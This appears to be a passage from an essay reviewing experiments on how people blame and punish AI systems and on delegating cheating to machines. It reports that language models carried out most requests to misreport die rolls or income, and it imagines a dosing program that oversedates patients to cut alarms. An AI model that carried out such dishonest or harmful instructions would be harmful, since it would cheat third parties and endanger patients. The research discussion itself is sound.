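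The way a company describes its system can also affect blame. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, average blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. A hospital that described its dosing program as several cooperating components might similarly be blamed less for connecting it to the pumps.

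*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tested whether people blame an AI system more if it gives a discriminatory reason for its decision. Participants blamed the developer and the user more, but not the system. The paper raises the concern that people who don't blame the system are failing to denounce discrimination, and it cites earlier work in which people became more likely to endorse stereotypes after an algorithm's unfair decision. But participants did denounce the developer and the user, and anyone who thinks that only moral agents can do wrong could say that these were exactly the right parties to blame. The evidence on stereotypes is also mixed. In one of the experiments by Bigman and colleagues, agreement that men are better at mathematics was equally low whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated against women.

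### Wanting a punishment that won't work

Many people want to punish machines as well as blame them, though blaming a machine doesn't commit anyone to punishing it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story set in medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human committed an offence. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the human. The type of offender explained about 16% of the variation in these answers.

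Participants thought the machines had hardly been aware of what they were doing, rating their awareness at 0.54 on average, compared with 1.92 for the human. They doubted that punishing a machine would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89 on a scale from −2 to 2) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They were more hopeful that a machine could learn from what it had done wrong (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine couldn't pay damages. A smaller study with a representative sample of 244 people had similar results.

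The participants answered the questions about whether punishment would work before they read the story. People usually try to be consistent, so this order should have made them less willing to punish, which makes the conflict in their answers more striking. However, a significant number of participants wanted no punishment for the machine.

Lima and colleagues see their results as support for Danaher's claim that there is a retribution gap. They also suggest that people may really want the machine to reform. Their data don't support this suggestion, because people who thought a machine could learn were no keener to punish it than people who didn't (a correlation of −0.02). People who expected punishment to deter machines or satisfy the demand for retribution did want more of it, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28. The researchers also mention that people may want to punish the machine to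 teach other humans that the act was wrong.

Someone who puts outcomes first can use these answers to argue that punishing machines is pointless even by the public's own standards, so engineers should repair them and courts should make someone pay compensation. Someone who puts agency first can argue that people's ratings of awareness show they partly recognise that the machine doesn't deserve punishment. Neither view explains what to do if people accept both objections and still want to punish the machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that punishing developers and users won't necessarily satisfy people as punishing the AI would. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a court had already punished the manufacturer, then asking whether they still wanted the machine to suffer.

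### Cheating through a machine

The experiments described so far asked people to judge a story. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) instead gave people a chance to cheat. In their first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent per reported point. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

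Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. Others had to have a machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for which number it should report for each roll, about 50% when they trained it by choosing a set of example reports, and about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The odds of being honest were 12.6 times as high for people who reported the rolls themselves or wrote rules as for those who used the two vaguer methods. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were similar among those who did.

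The researchers explain that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. That is plausible, but the dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, though random settings would have raised those too. The result for explicit rules is harder to explain this way, because those people had to write down the false numbers. Their honesty was still 20 percentage points lower than that of people who did their own reporting, a gap the researchers had not expected.

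The machines in these two experiments were simple algorithms. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a machine and a person, to find out whether they would ask the machine to do things they wouldn't ask of the person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for humans. In a similar experiment about declaring income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their earnings and humans to declare 85.0%. So people may be only slightly more willing to use a machine than a human helper for something dishonest.

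Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. If people asked machines to cheat half as often as they asked humans, a machine that obeyed 95% of the requests would still cheat more often than human helpers who obeyed 40%.

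The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since released many newer models, so these rates are a poor guide to how current systems would behave. With the die rolls, general reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four models. The most effective measure was adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of each user's instructions. The results about what people ask for are likely to remain valid longer because they depend less on the model.

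Someone who puts outcomes first can treat the human refusals as a low propensity to cheat, without asking whether conscience or embarrassment caused them. The remedy would be to avoid vague controls and build machines that refuse. People who think agency matters can argue that the refusals show what a society loses when it replaces moral agents with machines. They can add that the vague controls were tempting because nobody had to feel like the person who told the lie. They consider it important that whoever sets the dial has to answer for what the machine does.

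Both readings can be true, and both apply to the hospital. A manager who wanted a quiet ward at night might be ashamed to tell a nurse to oversedate the patients, and the nurse might well refuse. With a dosing program, the manager could ask for fewer alarms and never find out how the program reduced them.
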